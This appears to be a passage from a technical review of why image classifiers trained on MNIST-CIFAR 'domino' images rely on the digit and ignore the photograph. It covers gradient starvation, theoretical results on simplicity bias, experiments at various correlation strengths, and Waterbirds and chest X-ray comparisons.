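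The difference in brackets can be large, which makes decoding easy, even when the product is zero because the output weights are orthogonal to that difference. The product also equals the average change in the logit when an experimenter swaps the photograph and keeps the digit fixed. Comparing outputs for these image pairs would therefore give the same average effect as inspecting the last layer, and neither method requires a decoder.

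Earlier layers are harder, because what follows them isn't a weighted sum. An experimenter would have to change the network's activations there, which are the values it computes for a particular image. None of the domino studies above does this. Chew and Wang change the input and observe the features, Yunis restricts the weights during training, and Kirichenko and colleagues replace the last layer.

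Stacked dominoes suit this kind of experiment because many positions in the feature maps respond to only one half of the image. An experimenter could run the network on a zero above an automobile, overwrite the activations in the lower part of one layer with those from a zero above a truck, and let the network finish its computation. Repeating this at each layer would show where changing the vehicle stops affecting the logit. If a decoder could still identify the vehicle at a layer where overwriting did not affect the logit, the network would be encoding the vehicle there without using it.

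## Why training might stop at the digit

A network that follows only the digit could have reached that state in three ways. It may never have learned anything about the photographs. It may have needed more training than it got. Or it may have learned something useful and then lost it. The finished networks could make identical predictions in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to decode the vehicle from the internal features at several points during training:

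| History of the CIFAR half | Decoded accuracy during training, relative to a digit-only network | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Never higher | None |
| Not learned before training stopped | Level at first, perhaps starting to rise | Rises |
| Learned and then lost | Higher for a while, then falls back | Stays low or falls further |

The digit-only network has to be at the same stage of training as the network it is compared with. Kirichenko and colleagues compared finished networks at 100% correlation. Any of the three histories could leave decoded accuracy about equal to the digit-only baseline by then, so their comparison does not show which one occurred.

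### The shrinking gradient

Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and images that the network already classifies confidently contribute little to that gradient. Let $m$ be the logit of the right class minus the logit of the wrong one, and let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the right class. The two-class cross-entropy loss for an image and the size of its slope are

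$$\ell = \ln(1+e^{-m}) = -\ln p, \qquad \left|\frac{d\ell}{dm}\right| = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 1-p.$$

The image's whole contribution to the gradient is multiplied by $1-p$, including the part that would teach the network about the photograph.

| Probability of the right class | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

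It makes no difference which half of the image made the network confident. Once the network can classify the digits, the photographs lose nearly all their influence on training, even if it still can't tell a truck from an automobile.

Shah and colleagues stopped training when the training loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 epochs. At a loss of 0.01, the average weight of an image in the gradient is at most 0.00995, about a fiftieth of its starting value. It can be much lower if a few images account for most of the loss. If one image in 500 had a loss of 5 and the rest had almost none, the average loss would be 0.01 but the average weight would be 0.002. Those few images, probably ones with badly written digits, would then supply nearly all of the remaining gradient. The network could use the photographs to classify them, but it could also memorise those images.

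The paper does not report when each network stopped training. Zeros and ones are so easy to separate that the loss probably fell below 0.01 within the first few epochs. If so, the photographs strongly influenced training only briefly.

Would it have helped to ignore the loss and train for all 500 epochs? Probably not much, because the learning rate fell to a fifth of its value every 30 epochs. Added up over 500 epochs, the learning rates equal only

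$$30 \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \dots) = 37.5$$

epochs at the initial rate. If the average weight stayed at 0.00995 for all of them, the photographs would receive as much signal as in $37.5 \times 0.00995/0.5 \approx 0.75$ epochs at the starting weight and rate. The true figure would be lower, since the loss would keep falling. This is a rough estimate, because the gradient also depends on how strongly the logits respond to each network weight, and that changes during training. But it shows that 500 epochs on dominoes are not comparable to 500 epochs on photographs alone.

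### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation occurs when one feature reduces the loss quickly and so deprives the others of gradient. Morwani and colleagues say that Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) proposed it as a possible cause of simplicity bias in the "lazy" regime, where a network's weights hardly move from their starting values. Morwani and colleagues add that the conditions for it are hard to interpret.

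A small linear model, which is not from either paper, shows the basic effect. Suppose the digit and the photograph each supply one number that always agrees with the label, but the digit's number is ten times larger. The network learns one weight for each, starting from zero:

$$m = 10\,w_1 + w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{10}{1+e^m}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^m}.$$

The digit's weight grows ten times faster and acts on a number ten times larger, so the digit always contributes 100 times as much to $m$ as the photograph does. The table compares this network with one that has only the photograph, after equal training times:

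| Training time | Photograph's contribution to $m$, with the digit present | Photograph's contribution to $m$, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network with both reaches a loss of 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.45 |
| 100 times as long | 0.091 | 4.6 |

A network trained on the photograph alone would eventually bring the loss down to 0.01. When the digit is also present, training for 100 times as long only doubles the photograph's small contribution. That contribution never stops growing, but it grows so slowly that nobody could distinguish this network from one that had stopped learning.

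In the lazy regime, starvation would also have little effect on decoding, because the internal features would barely move from their random starting values. Decoded accuracy would therefore stay close to that of an untrained network, and information about the photograph would be missing mainly from the output. Domino networks probably don't train in this regime, since they learn features that suit their data.

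### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues prove that a small network can ignore a complex feature even when the gradient does not shrink. Their artificial data has $d$ numbers per example. The first equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. The second is 0 in class $-1$, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability in class $+1$. They call this second number a three-slab coordinate, because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The remaining $d-2$ numbers are random noise. Each of the first two numbers predicts the label perfectly, but only the first can do so with a single cut-off.

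The network has one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Its output weights stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{k}$, and training changes only the input weights, which start at small random values. The proof assumes a training set of at least the order of $d^2$ examples and a number of gradient steps that doesn't grow with $d$. With high probability, the test error is then close to zero and each hidden unit's input weights satisfy

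$$|w_{\text{linear}}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{\text{slab}}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right)$$

when $d$ is large. The $O$ means "at most a constant times". If $d$ rises from 100 to 10,000, the limit on the slab weight becomes 20 times smaller relative to the linear weight. The theorem's limit for all the noise weights together works out, per noise coordinate, at about the same size as the limit for the slab weight. The network therefore gives a perfectly predictive number about as little weight as it might give a useless one.

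The slab weight stays small because its gradients cancel. The gradient for an input weight depends on the average of the label times the input over the examples that activate the unit. For the linear coordinate, this product is always $+1$. For the slab coordinate, it is 0 in class $-1$, and in class $+1$ it is $+1$ as often as $-1$. The average is close to zero unless the unit responds more to one side of the slab than the other, which requires the slab weight to be nonzero already. So the slab weight can grow only in proportion to its current small value, while the linear weight grows steadily from the first step.

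The proof uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-m)$, for which every example has a weight of 1 until $m$ reaches 1, and 0 afterwards. About half the units respond to each class, so a linear weight of $2/\sqrt{k}$ gives

$$m = \frac{k}{2} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}} = 1.$$

The theorem thus describes the network just before the loss reaches zero. Until then every example has full weight, so starvation can't explain why the complex feature is "never learned". The complex feature gets too small a gradient at the start, and training ends once the simple feature has brought the loss to zero.

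The theorem does not cover deep networks on dominoes because its network has one trained layer and receives each feature as a ready-made number, while deep networks train all their layers and combine pixels into features. Another reason is that cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a small gradient remains after the network learns the digit.

Most importantly, photographs don't have the exact symmetry that makes the slab gradients cancel. The average truck looks somewhat different from the average automobile, so even a single weighted sum of the pixels should tell them apart better than chance, and a domino network should get some useful signal from the photographs in its first steps. The theorem shows that a network can miss a complex feature completely, but the effect is probably weaker for photographs than for the slab coordinate.

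### Features that grow first

Tsoy and Konstantinov explain simplicity bias by differences in how fast hidden units grow. Their theory covers networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They divide training into three stages.

In the first stage, the weights are so small that every logit is close to zero and every image has a gradient weight of about 0.5. The units therefore hardly affect each other. A unit with input weights $v$ changes at a rate that depends on

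$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi(v,x_i),$$

where $\phi(v,x_i)$ is the unit's activation for image $i$, $y_i$ is the label and $n$ is the number of images. $G$ measures how closely the unit's activation follows the label. While its direction stays the same, a unit grows like money at compound interest, at a rate equal to the size of $G$ for that direction.

Compound growth turns a moderate difference in rates into a large difference in size. Suppose the input and output weights of two units all start at $10^{-6}$, and one unit's weights grow at half the rate of the other's. When the faster unit's weights reach $10^{-2}$, the slower unit's have reached only $10^{-4}$. A unit's effect on the output is its input weight times its output weight, so the faster unit has 10,000 times the effect of the slower one. If the weights had all started at $10^{-4}$, the factor would be only 100.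 Smaller starting weights therefore make the bias stronger.

Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that the units that come to dominate line up with the few directions in which $G$ is strongest, and that these directions don't depend on the number of hidden units. In the second stage, the dominant units grow to ordinary size without turning much. The network then behaves like a much smaller one with a single unit for each direction. This part of the proof holds for general datasets, except in degenerate cases where an example is at a right angle to one of these directions.

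The third stage continues until the loss approaches zero, and its proof requires much stronger assumptions. The data must be arranged symmetrically, with one class at the two ends of one axis and the other class at the two ends of a second axis. The proof also assumes that a network with four hidden units settles into the expected solution, which Tsoy and Konstantinov support with simulations. Under these assumptions, a large network ends up pointing in the same direction as the four-unit network. All other features become negligible by comparison but need not disappear.

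They also trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on this kind of data. Almost all the units ended up in the four predicted directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights.

For the theory to explain dominoes, the digit would have to dominate the directions with the strongest $G$. This is plausible, since a few pixels separate most zeros from ones, but Tsoy and Konstantinov do not calculate $G$ for dominoes. The strongest directions might not ignore the photograph completely. For a unit that is active on every image, $G$ is strongest when the input weights are proportional to the average image of class $+1$ minus that of class $-1$. In the CIFAR half, this is the average truck minus the average automobile. The first units to grow could therefore include a faint, blurred photograph detector alongside a strong digit detector, which would fit weak use of the photograph better than strict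 invariance to it.

The theory also depends on small starting weights. On artificial data, Shah and colleagues multiplied the usual starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the networks still used only the simplest feature. Small starting weights may strengthen the bias toward simple features, but they weren't necessary for it on that data.

### Can a network lose what it has learned?

Shah and colleagues tested this directly on artificial data. They trained a network to classify using only complex features. They then blended its weights with random ones, replaced one of the features it didn't use with a simple linear feature, and continued training.

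When trained weights made up at most half of the blend, the network switched entirely to the simple feature. With a larger share of trained weights, its reliance on the complex features still fell considerably. Even the network that started with its trained weights unchanged began to use the simple feature too, which the researchers suggest may be because its training loss wasn't quite zero. So a network can abandon a complex feature it already uses.

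No one has reported the equivalent experiment on dominoes, in which a network would first learn the photographs under random digits and then train on the original dataset. The closest evidence that networks lose features they have learned is that decoded accuracy falls late in training on ten-class dominoes. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute this fall to simple features outgrowing the rest.

Another possible cause of the fall in decoded accuracy is weight decay, which shrank every weight slightly at each training step. Features that still reduce the loss get enough gradient to make up for this, but other features fade. With the settings used (decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.125), a weight that received no gradient between epochs 64 and 256 would shrink by a factor of more than a million. The theory doesn't include weight decay, so the fall is not clean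 evidence for its third stage. Repeating the run without weight decay would show how much of the fall it caused.

Weight decay is less likely to explain the behavior of the 2020 networks. Shah and colleagues set it ten times lower, and their stopping rule probably ended training before it had much effect.

### What the limit of training looks like

Morwani and colleagues prove a result about where training ends for networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They assume that the features are independent within each class and that only one feature can separate the classes with a single cut-off. They also assume that at least one other feature separates the classes perfectly with a more complicated boundary. The simple feature's values must lie at least a distance $\gamma \ge 1$ from its cut-off.

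If training converges and some further technical conditions hold, only two kinds of hidden unit remain, one for each class. Both use only the simple feature, so the final output does not depend on the complex features, however many there are.

The proof relies on an earlier result that such networks end up with the largest possible margin. This need not contradict the argument that a large-margin classifier should combine the two halves of a domino, because "margin" means something different there. In that argument it is how far the *input* must move before the answer changes, whereas in the theorem it is how large the *output* can be for a given total size of the network's weights. A complex feature needs several hidden units, and under the theorem's conditions the same weight produces a larger output when used for the simple feature. A network could therefore maximise the theorem's margin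 and still be easy to fool with small changes to the input.

A second theorem covers the lazy regime, with more specialised data. Its conclusion is weaker, because the complex features could still change the logits, though not the predicted class.

Morwani and colleagues also ran an experiment on MNIST-CIFAR. They took a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, froze it, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on its 2,048 output features. The frozen network was trained on photographs, so it should already supply useful information about vehicles. They then looked for a few directions in this feature space that determined the answer. To test them, they took the part of the features along those directions from one image and everything else from another:

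| Type of starting weights | Directions kept | Accuracy on the original images | Answers that match the image supplying those directions | Answers that match the image supplying the rest | Change in logits from replacing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich (the network learns new features) | 1 | 99.69% | 94.15% | 55.2% | 38.97% |
| Lazy | 2 | 99.74% | 99.45% | 49.83% | 24.9% |

One or two directions out of 2,048 largely determined the answer. But replacing the rest of the features still changed the logits by 25% to 39% of their size, so the networks were not invariant to them. In the rich case, the rest of the features also decided the answer in about 11% of the mixtures whose two source images belonged to different classes.

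The experiment doesn't show that the important directions describe the digit. They are directions in the ResNet's features, and each could mix information from both halves of the image. Redrawing the digits and photographs in the original images would show whether the directions describe the digit.

In a follow-up, Morwani and colleagues removed the important directions and trained a second network on what was left. Within each class, the logits of the two networks had a correlation of 79%, compared with almost 100% for two networks trained independently in the ordinary way. If the first network had used only the digit and the second only the photograph, the correlation should have been close to zero, assuming digits and photographs were paired at random within each class. This indirect evidence suggests that the second network still used much of the same information as the first, so the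 removal probably did not eliminate the digit.

They also found that, with rich starting weights, the first layer came to depend on far fewer directions towards the end of training. This fits the idea that, after a network has learned the task, training keeps narrowing the features it uses. But the frozen ResNet did not change, so whatever it encoded about the photographs was still available to a decoder.

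### Learning the photograph after the digit

The theories so far mostly assume that the simple feature is always right. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied what happens to the core feature when the spurious one is sometimes wrong. They mainly used artificial yes-or-no features whose difficulty they could control, and gave the network new examples at every step so it could not memorise them.

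Let $\lambda$ be the correlation strength. Suppose the network has learned to use the spurious feature as well as possible and has learned nothing else. It then gives the class indicated by that feature a probability of $\lambda$. Examples where the feature is right make up a share $\lambda$ of the data and have a gradient weight of $1-\lambda$. Examples where it is wrong make up a share $1-\lambda$ and have a weight of $\lambda$. The average weight is

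$$\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda = 2\lambda(1-\lambda).$$

The spurious correlation shrinks the gradient for learning the core feature to $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ of what it would be without the correlation. This is 36% at $\lambda = 0.9$, about 4% at $\lambda = 0.99$, and zero at $\lambda = 1$.

The original dominoes have $\lambda = 1$. In a real network, the average weight approaches zero but never reaches it, because that would require infinitely large logits. At the 2020 stopping point, it was still up to 2% of its starting value, about the same as at $\lambda = 0.995$. But at $\lambda = 0.995$, occasional wrong digits keep the gradient at that level until the network learns the photograph, while at $\lambda = 1$ it keeps falling.

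Qiu and colleagues found that simpler spurious features slowed learning of the core feature more, as the formula would suggest if the network learns the simpler feature earlier. A spurious feature almost as complex as the core one still caused a delay. When a network could learn the features in small steps, it learned some of both at the same time rather than in two separate phases.

The paper also includes a domino experiment with zeros and ones above automobiles and trucks, at $\lambda = 0.9$, and reports that training followed a similar course to that on the artificial data. The main text plots the results as curves but gives no accuracies. Because the digit is right for only 90% of the images, the experiment can't show what happens when it is always right.

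They also found that networks tended to learn the two features with separate groups of units, so the units for the spurious feature stopped receiving any gradient towards the core one. For image networks, they checked this by retraining the last layer once for each feature, and few units got large weights both times. This seems to conflict with Chew and Wang's finding that most last-layer features in a domino network respond to both halves. Both findings could be true, because a unit can respond to the digit and the photograph but be useful for predicting only one of them.

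### Would more training help?

The accounts give different answers for a network trained on perfect digits:

| Account | What happens to the complex feature if training continues |
|---|---|
| Linear model of starvation | Its contribution grows extremely slowly and stays a fixed share of the total |
| Shah and colleagues' theorem | The proof stops when the simple feature removes the loss |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov | It becomes negligible relative to the features that grew first |
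| Morwani and colleagues | The final network doesn't use it, if the conditions for the rich regime hold |
| Qiu and colleagues | The gradient for learning it approaches zero |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as losing a feature. If the digit's contribution to the logit grew from 5 to 10 while the photograph's grew from 0.05 to 0.06, the photograph's share would fall from 1% to 0.6%, although the network had learned slightly more about it. The limits in Tsoy and Konstantinov and in Morwani and colleagues concern shares of this kind. Their results don't imply that information about the photograph disappears from the features, or even that the photograph's absolute effect on the logits shrinks.

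The accounts also differ on imperfect digits, mainly because their assumptions differ. Qiu and colleagues found that their artificial networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $\lambda = 0.99$, so a network stopped early could appear to have ignored it. The limits in the other two theories apply to data that the simple features can classify perfectly, so they don't rule out this late learning.

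It seems most likely that networks trained on the original two-class dominoes never learned the photographs, apart from incidental features and perhaps a blurred average of each vehicle. They probably learned the digits within a few epochs, which left very little gradient for learning the photographs. The evidence that networks learn a feature and then lose it comes from artificial data and from ten-class networks trained with stronger weight decay than the 2020 networks. But none of these studies reports decoded accuracy during training for two-class dominoes at 100% correlation, so this explanation is still an inference.

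An experimenter could also test whether the shrinking gradient is the cause. They could replace cross-entropy with a loss that counts every image equally, however confident the network is, and limit the size of the network's weights so the logits can't grow without bound. If decoded accuracy for vehicles then rose well above the digit-only baseline, starvation would be a good explanation. If it stayed level, the photographs' weak signal at the start of training would be a more likely cause.

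## When reliance on the digit is not complete

If networks use only the digit because it always predicts the label correctly and because the photograph is much harder to learn, changing either condition should make them use the photograph. The evidence is stronger for the first condition than for the second, but networks don't always use the photograph even when the digit is sometimes wrong.

### One mismatched image in a hundred

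When every digit matches the label, a network that uses only the digit can bring its training loss as close to zero as it likes by making its logits larger. A few mismatched images take this option away, because a confident wrong answer has a very large loss. The best a digit-only network can then do is to give the digit's class a probability equal to the correlation strength $\lambda$. Its average loss is

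$$-\lambda\ln\lambda-(1-\lambda)\ln(1-\lambda).$$

The lowest average cross-entropy loss a network can reach using only the digit is 0 at 100% correlation between digit and label, 0.056 at 99% and 0.199 at 95%. At 99%, each image whose digit doesn't match its label has a loss of 4.6, and these images account for about four-fifths of the total. A network that used only the digit at 99% could therefore never have reached the loss of 0.01 at which Shah and colleagues stopped training.

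Accuracy on new mismatched images shows whether a network has learned the photographs or memorised the mismatched images it was trained on, which training loss doesn't show. By that measure, the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained at 99% and 95% had learned something general about the photographs.

The strong weight decay may have helped. It was 0.001, 20 times the value in the 2020 image experiments. Strong weight decay discourages memorising individual exceptions, which usually takes large weights.

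### A feature that is right only 95% of the time

Shah and colleagues found the opposite in their artificial data, where fully connected networks relied on a linear feature that gave 95% accuracy and ignored 49 other features that each predicted the label perfectly.

In 90% of the examples, the linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for class $+1$ and between −1 and −0.1 for class $-1$. In the other 10%, it lies anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class, so it is on the wrong side of zero for half of them. Each of the other features has seven separate bands of values that alternate between the classes.

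Shah and colleagues tried hard to find a network that used the better features. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on 40,000 examples, for up to 10 million updates. For each of six network sizes, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the one with the best validation accuracy.

The selected networks got 98.4% to 99.9% of the training examples right, although the linear feature can account for only 95%. But they did no better than 95% on new examples, so they had memorised most of the exceptions to the linear feature without learning a rule that explained them.

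Larger values of weight decay prevented this memorisation, but the networks still didn't learn the banded features. Accuracy stayed at 95% on both the training and test data, even after 10 million updates. The networks still got about 2,000 training examples wrong, which is a problem for the idea that a few persistent errors are enough to end complete reliance on a simple feature. However, strong weight decay may also make the banded features hard to learn, since a boundary with many pieces needs more weight than a straight one. The networks that learned the banded features when the linear one was absent had a smaller weight decay of 0.0005.

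In a related experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uncertain in half the examples, so it alone could give only 75% accuracy. Every network still relied on it. Combining the predictions of 3, 5 or 10 networks left accuracy at 75%, because they all made the same mistakes. This is weaker evidence because the researchers deliberately used a training set small enough for the networks to overfit. The banded features may have been too hard to learn from so few examples.

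### Why the two results might differ

The amount of training signal doesn't seem to explain the contrast. On dominoes at 99%, the average gradient weight for a network that uses only the digit is about 0.02, by the formula from Qiu and colleagues' setting. On the artificial data, a network that used the linear feature as well as possible would give each class a probability of 50% in the uncertain 10% of examples and be almost certain about the rest. Its average weight would be about $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, which leaves more signal for the complex features than the dominoes do.

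The signal comes from different examples, though. In the artificial data, the linear feature is unreliable only when its value is near zero, so the network can safely become confident about the other 90% of examples. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the remaining signal comes from about 4,000 examples, which the network can memorise.

If 1% of zeros appear above trucks, the network cannot tell from the digit which zeros these are. It must therefore stay below full confidence on every image, and the images whose digit and photograph match supply half of the remaining gradient. Until the network memorises the exceptions, it continues to get some signal from all the photographs.

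| Difference | Artificial data | Dominoes at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Where the simple feature fails | Close to its cut-off | On ordinary, clear digits |
| Examples that supply the remaining gradient | Mostly the uncertain 10% | Half from matching images, half from mismatched ones |
| Average difference between classes in the complex feature | None | Probably some |
| Network | Fully connected, one or two hidden layers | ResNet-20 |

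Any of these differences might explain the contrast, and neither experiment separates them. Qiu and colleagues' results fit the idea that the type of error matters. Their spurious features had no uncertain zone, and their networks eventually learned the core feature at 99%, though they had no chance to memorise examples.

Moving 5% of the linear values to the wrong side at full strength would give the artificial data the same kind of error as the dominoes. The reverse test would replace 10% of the digits in the original dominoes with blends of a zero and a one. If networks memorised the blended images and still ignored the photographs, the location of the errors would be a good explanation. Training a fully connected network on dominoes at 99% would test whether convolution matters.

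### Conflicting results at 95%

At 95%, the comparison of SGD and Adam in *The Rich and the Simple* gives a less clear picture. Adam differs from SGD in adjusting the step size separately for each weight. All the accuracies are for the worst group:

| Optimizer | Original test images | Digit half black | Decoded from features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.8 ± 0.4% | 1.7 ± 1.8% | 71.0 ± 0.6% |
| Adam | 14.2 ± 3.2% | 20.6 ± 5.8% | 84.7 ± 0.2% |

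The network trained with Adam did not rely entirely on the digit, since its predictions matched the photograph for about one in seven of the worst group's images.

The SGD result is much closer to complete reliance, at least in the worst group. The network may have done better on the other group of conflicting images. The score with a black digit half doesn't resolve this, because a worst-group accuracy of 1.7% means that the network put nearly all the images in one class, as it would if it treated the black half as a particular digit.

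This is hard to reconcile with the results of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose networks, also trained with SGD, learned the photographs well at 95% correlation. At the same correlation strength, Chew and Wang's ten-class network classified 67.5% of conflicting images correctly. So correlation strength alone doesn't determine how much a network uses the photograph. If the SGD network with 0.8% accuracy fitted all its training images, it must have memorised the mismatched ones, as the artificial networks did. If its training ended earlier, it may not have fitted them. Its accuracy on the mismatched training images would distinguish between these explanations.

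Adam does not always lead networks to use more complex features. When Shah and colleagues trained networks with Adam on artificial data with perfectly predictive features, the networks still relied only on the simplest one. This result is compatible with the one on the 95% dominoes because the two datasets differ in the type of feature and in the reliability of the simple one.

### Swapping the datasets

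One way to test whether the second half must be much harder is to keep the correlation at 100% and change the images. *Beyond Distribution Shift* does this with a ResNet-18 and pairs whose top half is either harder or easier than the bottom half.

The paper measures difficulty by prediction depth, which is how early in a network an example is settled. At each layer, the experimenter finds the 29 training images whose features are most similar to those of the test image, and uses their labels to predict its class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes. Averaging over many images gives a value for the whole dataset:

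| Dataset | Average prediction depth |
|---|---|
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch added | 1.1 |
| MNIST | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.9 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 5.0 |
| SVHN | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.8 |

This supplies a measurement that the 2020 experiment lacked, showing that MNIST is easier for a network than CIFAR-10. The values seem to come from a different network, VGG16, and the paper stresses that difficulty depends on the network. But the researchers found the same order for five of these datasets (they left out SVHN) when they measured difficulty by the uncertainty of an ensemble of linear models. By that measure, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were almost equally difficult, at 0.49 and 0.53, while CIFAR-10 was at 1.59.

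The core-only accuracies for the domino pairs, averaged over four runs, were:

| Top half | Bottom half | Easier half | Accuracy with the top half black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Bottom | 99.5 ± 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Bottom | 99.0 ± 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Bottom | 98.3 ± 1.1% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Top | 50.8 ± 3.0% |
| MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Top | 50.5 ± 2.6% |
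| Patched Kuzushiji-MNIST | MNIST | Top | 68.8 ± 20.0% |

The first row puts airplanes and automobiles above the digits, which is close to the original dominoes with the halves swapped. The network needed only the digits to reach 99.5%, so its reliance on them doesn't depend on their position at the top. None of the pairs uses the original arrangement, with MNIST above CIFAR-10.

The scores near 50% are harder to interpret because a black top half isn't neutral. But they are consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on images with conflicting halves, where worst-group accuracy at 100% correlation was 0% whatever the bottom half showed.

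These results count against half of the third reading, because networks can follow a perfectly predictive top digit completely even when the bottom half is only moderately harder. The size of the gap in difficulty seems to matter more for what remains in the internal features, since at 100% correlation Kirichenko and colleagues decoded sevens and nines much better than automobiles and trucks.

Complete reliance was less consistent when the two halves were closest in difficulty. In the last pair, one class of Japanese character has a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner, and the other does not. An average of 69% with such a large spread could come from some runs that used only the patch and others that used the digit well. The researchers report that networks with different random starting weights came to use different features, and suggest that networks treat two features more equally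 when they are similarly difficult. The depth of 1.1 seems to describe a version with ten classes and a patch in every image, so the true gap in this experiment may be different.

### Contrast, padding and brightness

Besides being simpler than CIFAR photographs, MNIST digits are always centred, have bright strokes on a black background, and repeat each pixel value in all three colour channels. These properties may make the digit more *available*, meaning that its class has a large and consistent effect on the pixel values. A feature can be simple but barely available, such as a single pixel whose brightness differs only slightly between classes.

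This could matter because, in the linear model of gradient starvation, a feature's contribution to the logit grows with the square of its strength. Copying the digit into three channels instead of one triples its squared strength and therefore its contribution relative to the photograph's. Reducing the digit's contrast to a tenth would cut that relative contribution by a factor of 100. But a straight boundary could separate the faint digits as well as the bright ones, so their complexity by Shah and colleagues' definition would not change.

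The black border around the digit is less likely to be important. It is the same in every image, so it carries no information about the label. But it keeps the digit in a fixed position, which helps a network that has a separate weight for each pixel.

One existing result helps separate availability from complexity. When Kirichenko and colleagues put zeros and ones above sevens and nines, the networks relied entirely on the zeros and ones, even though both halves had the same format, background and brightness. So networks can rely entirely on one half even when it doesn't have higher contrast than the other. Availability could still play a part, because a zero and a one usually differ in many more pixels than a seven and a nine.

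In *The Rich and the Simple*, two-layer networks did not rely completely on a very simple feature. The researchers added a coloured patch of 2 by 2 pixels to MNIST digits. The patch was red on every zero and green on every one and two, so a network could have classified the images by the colour of a single pixel. They then tested the networks on images with the colours switched. A network that used only the patch would have scored 0%, but the network trained with SGD scored 66.6% and the one trained with Adam scored 86%.

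The patch covers only four of the 784 pixels, which may be why the digits still had so much influence. But the digits were also a fairly simple feature. The SGD network gave the same answer as a linear model on 95.5% of the test images, so it may have needed little more than a weighted sum of the patch and the digit's pixels. The experiment suggests that a simple feature dominates another simple feature only if it changes the input enough. It doesn't show what would happen if a faint digit were paired with a photograph.

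Shah and colleagues cite earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen that also suggests a feature's availability matters. Hermann and Lampinen found that training can increase a network's reliance on features that are already partly decodable before training. Random filters pass on strong, consistent differences between images more easily than subtle ones, so a bright digit would probably have an advantage from the first training step.

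A direct test would reduce the digit's contrast in stages while leaving the photograph unchanged. At each stage, the experimenter would train a new network and measure which half it relied on when the two conflicted. If networks still relied on digits much fainter than the photographs, complexity would be the better explanation. If they switched to the photographs while the digits were still easy to classify on their own, availability would have to be part of the explanation.

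### Waterbirds and other natural images

The Waterbirds results suggest that complete reliance on one clue may be less common outside dominoes. Besides the case in which the background always matched the bird, Kirichenko and colleagues tested weaker correlations and training without backgrounds. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet:

| Training images | Worst group, all combinations of bird and background | Worst group, birds on grey |
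|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even when the background was perfectly predictive, the network scored well above 0% in the worst group, so it used both parts of the image. Not all the errors come from relying on the background as a clue, since a network trained without backgrounds (last row) scored 20 percentage points lower when they appeared in the test. This may be because the backgrounds were unfamiliar or made the birds harder to recognise.

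Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading clue. When bird and background matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%. With perfect matching, the two tasks have the same training images divided into the same two classes, and only the labels used for testing differ. We can therefore combine the two figures if we assume that the separately trained networks behaved alike.

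When the bird and background conflict, any answer that is wrong about the bird is right about the background. The conflicting images show either a landbird on water or a waterbird on land. The first task implies that the network followed the bird in 38.4% of one kind, and the reversed task implies that it followed the bird in $100\%-36.1\%=63.9\%$ of the other. The network therefore followed neither clue consistently, whereas in the original dominoes it followed the digit in almost every conflict.

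The result doesn't show that natural images alone made the difference. The network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it probably had useful features for them before it saw Waterbirds. Birds and backgrounds also probably differ less in difficulty than digits and vehicles do.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* contains two other examples of partial reliance, both with clues that did not always match the label. In one, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish cows from birds in photographs where 90% of the cows were on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Its accuracy was 59.9% on photographs with the pattern reversed, where a network that used only the background would have scored about 10% or less. Training with balanced backgrounds raised accuracy to 80.2%, so the misleading background had lowered it by about 20 points.

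The other example comes from chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on X-rays, so a network can use it as a clue to the diagnosis. With the same healthy patients in both tests, a DenseNet-121 had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 when the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.74 when they did not. The network clearly benefited from the drains, but without them it still did much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Other irrelevant marks on the images might explain part of that.

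Training the Waterbirds network from random weights would show how much its use of the bird depended on ImageNet pretraining. The reverse experiment would start with the ImageNet network and train all its layers on the original dominoes. Morwani and colleagues instead kept their ResNet frozen. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' vision transformer test at 99% would show whether a few mismatched images are enough to make a transformer use the photographs.
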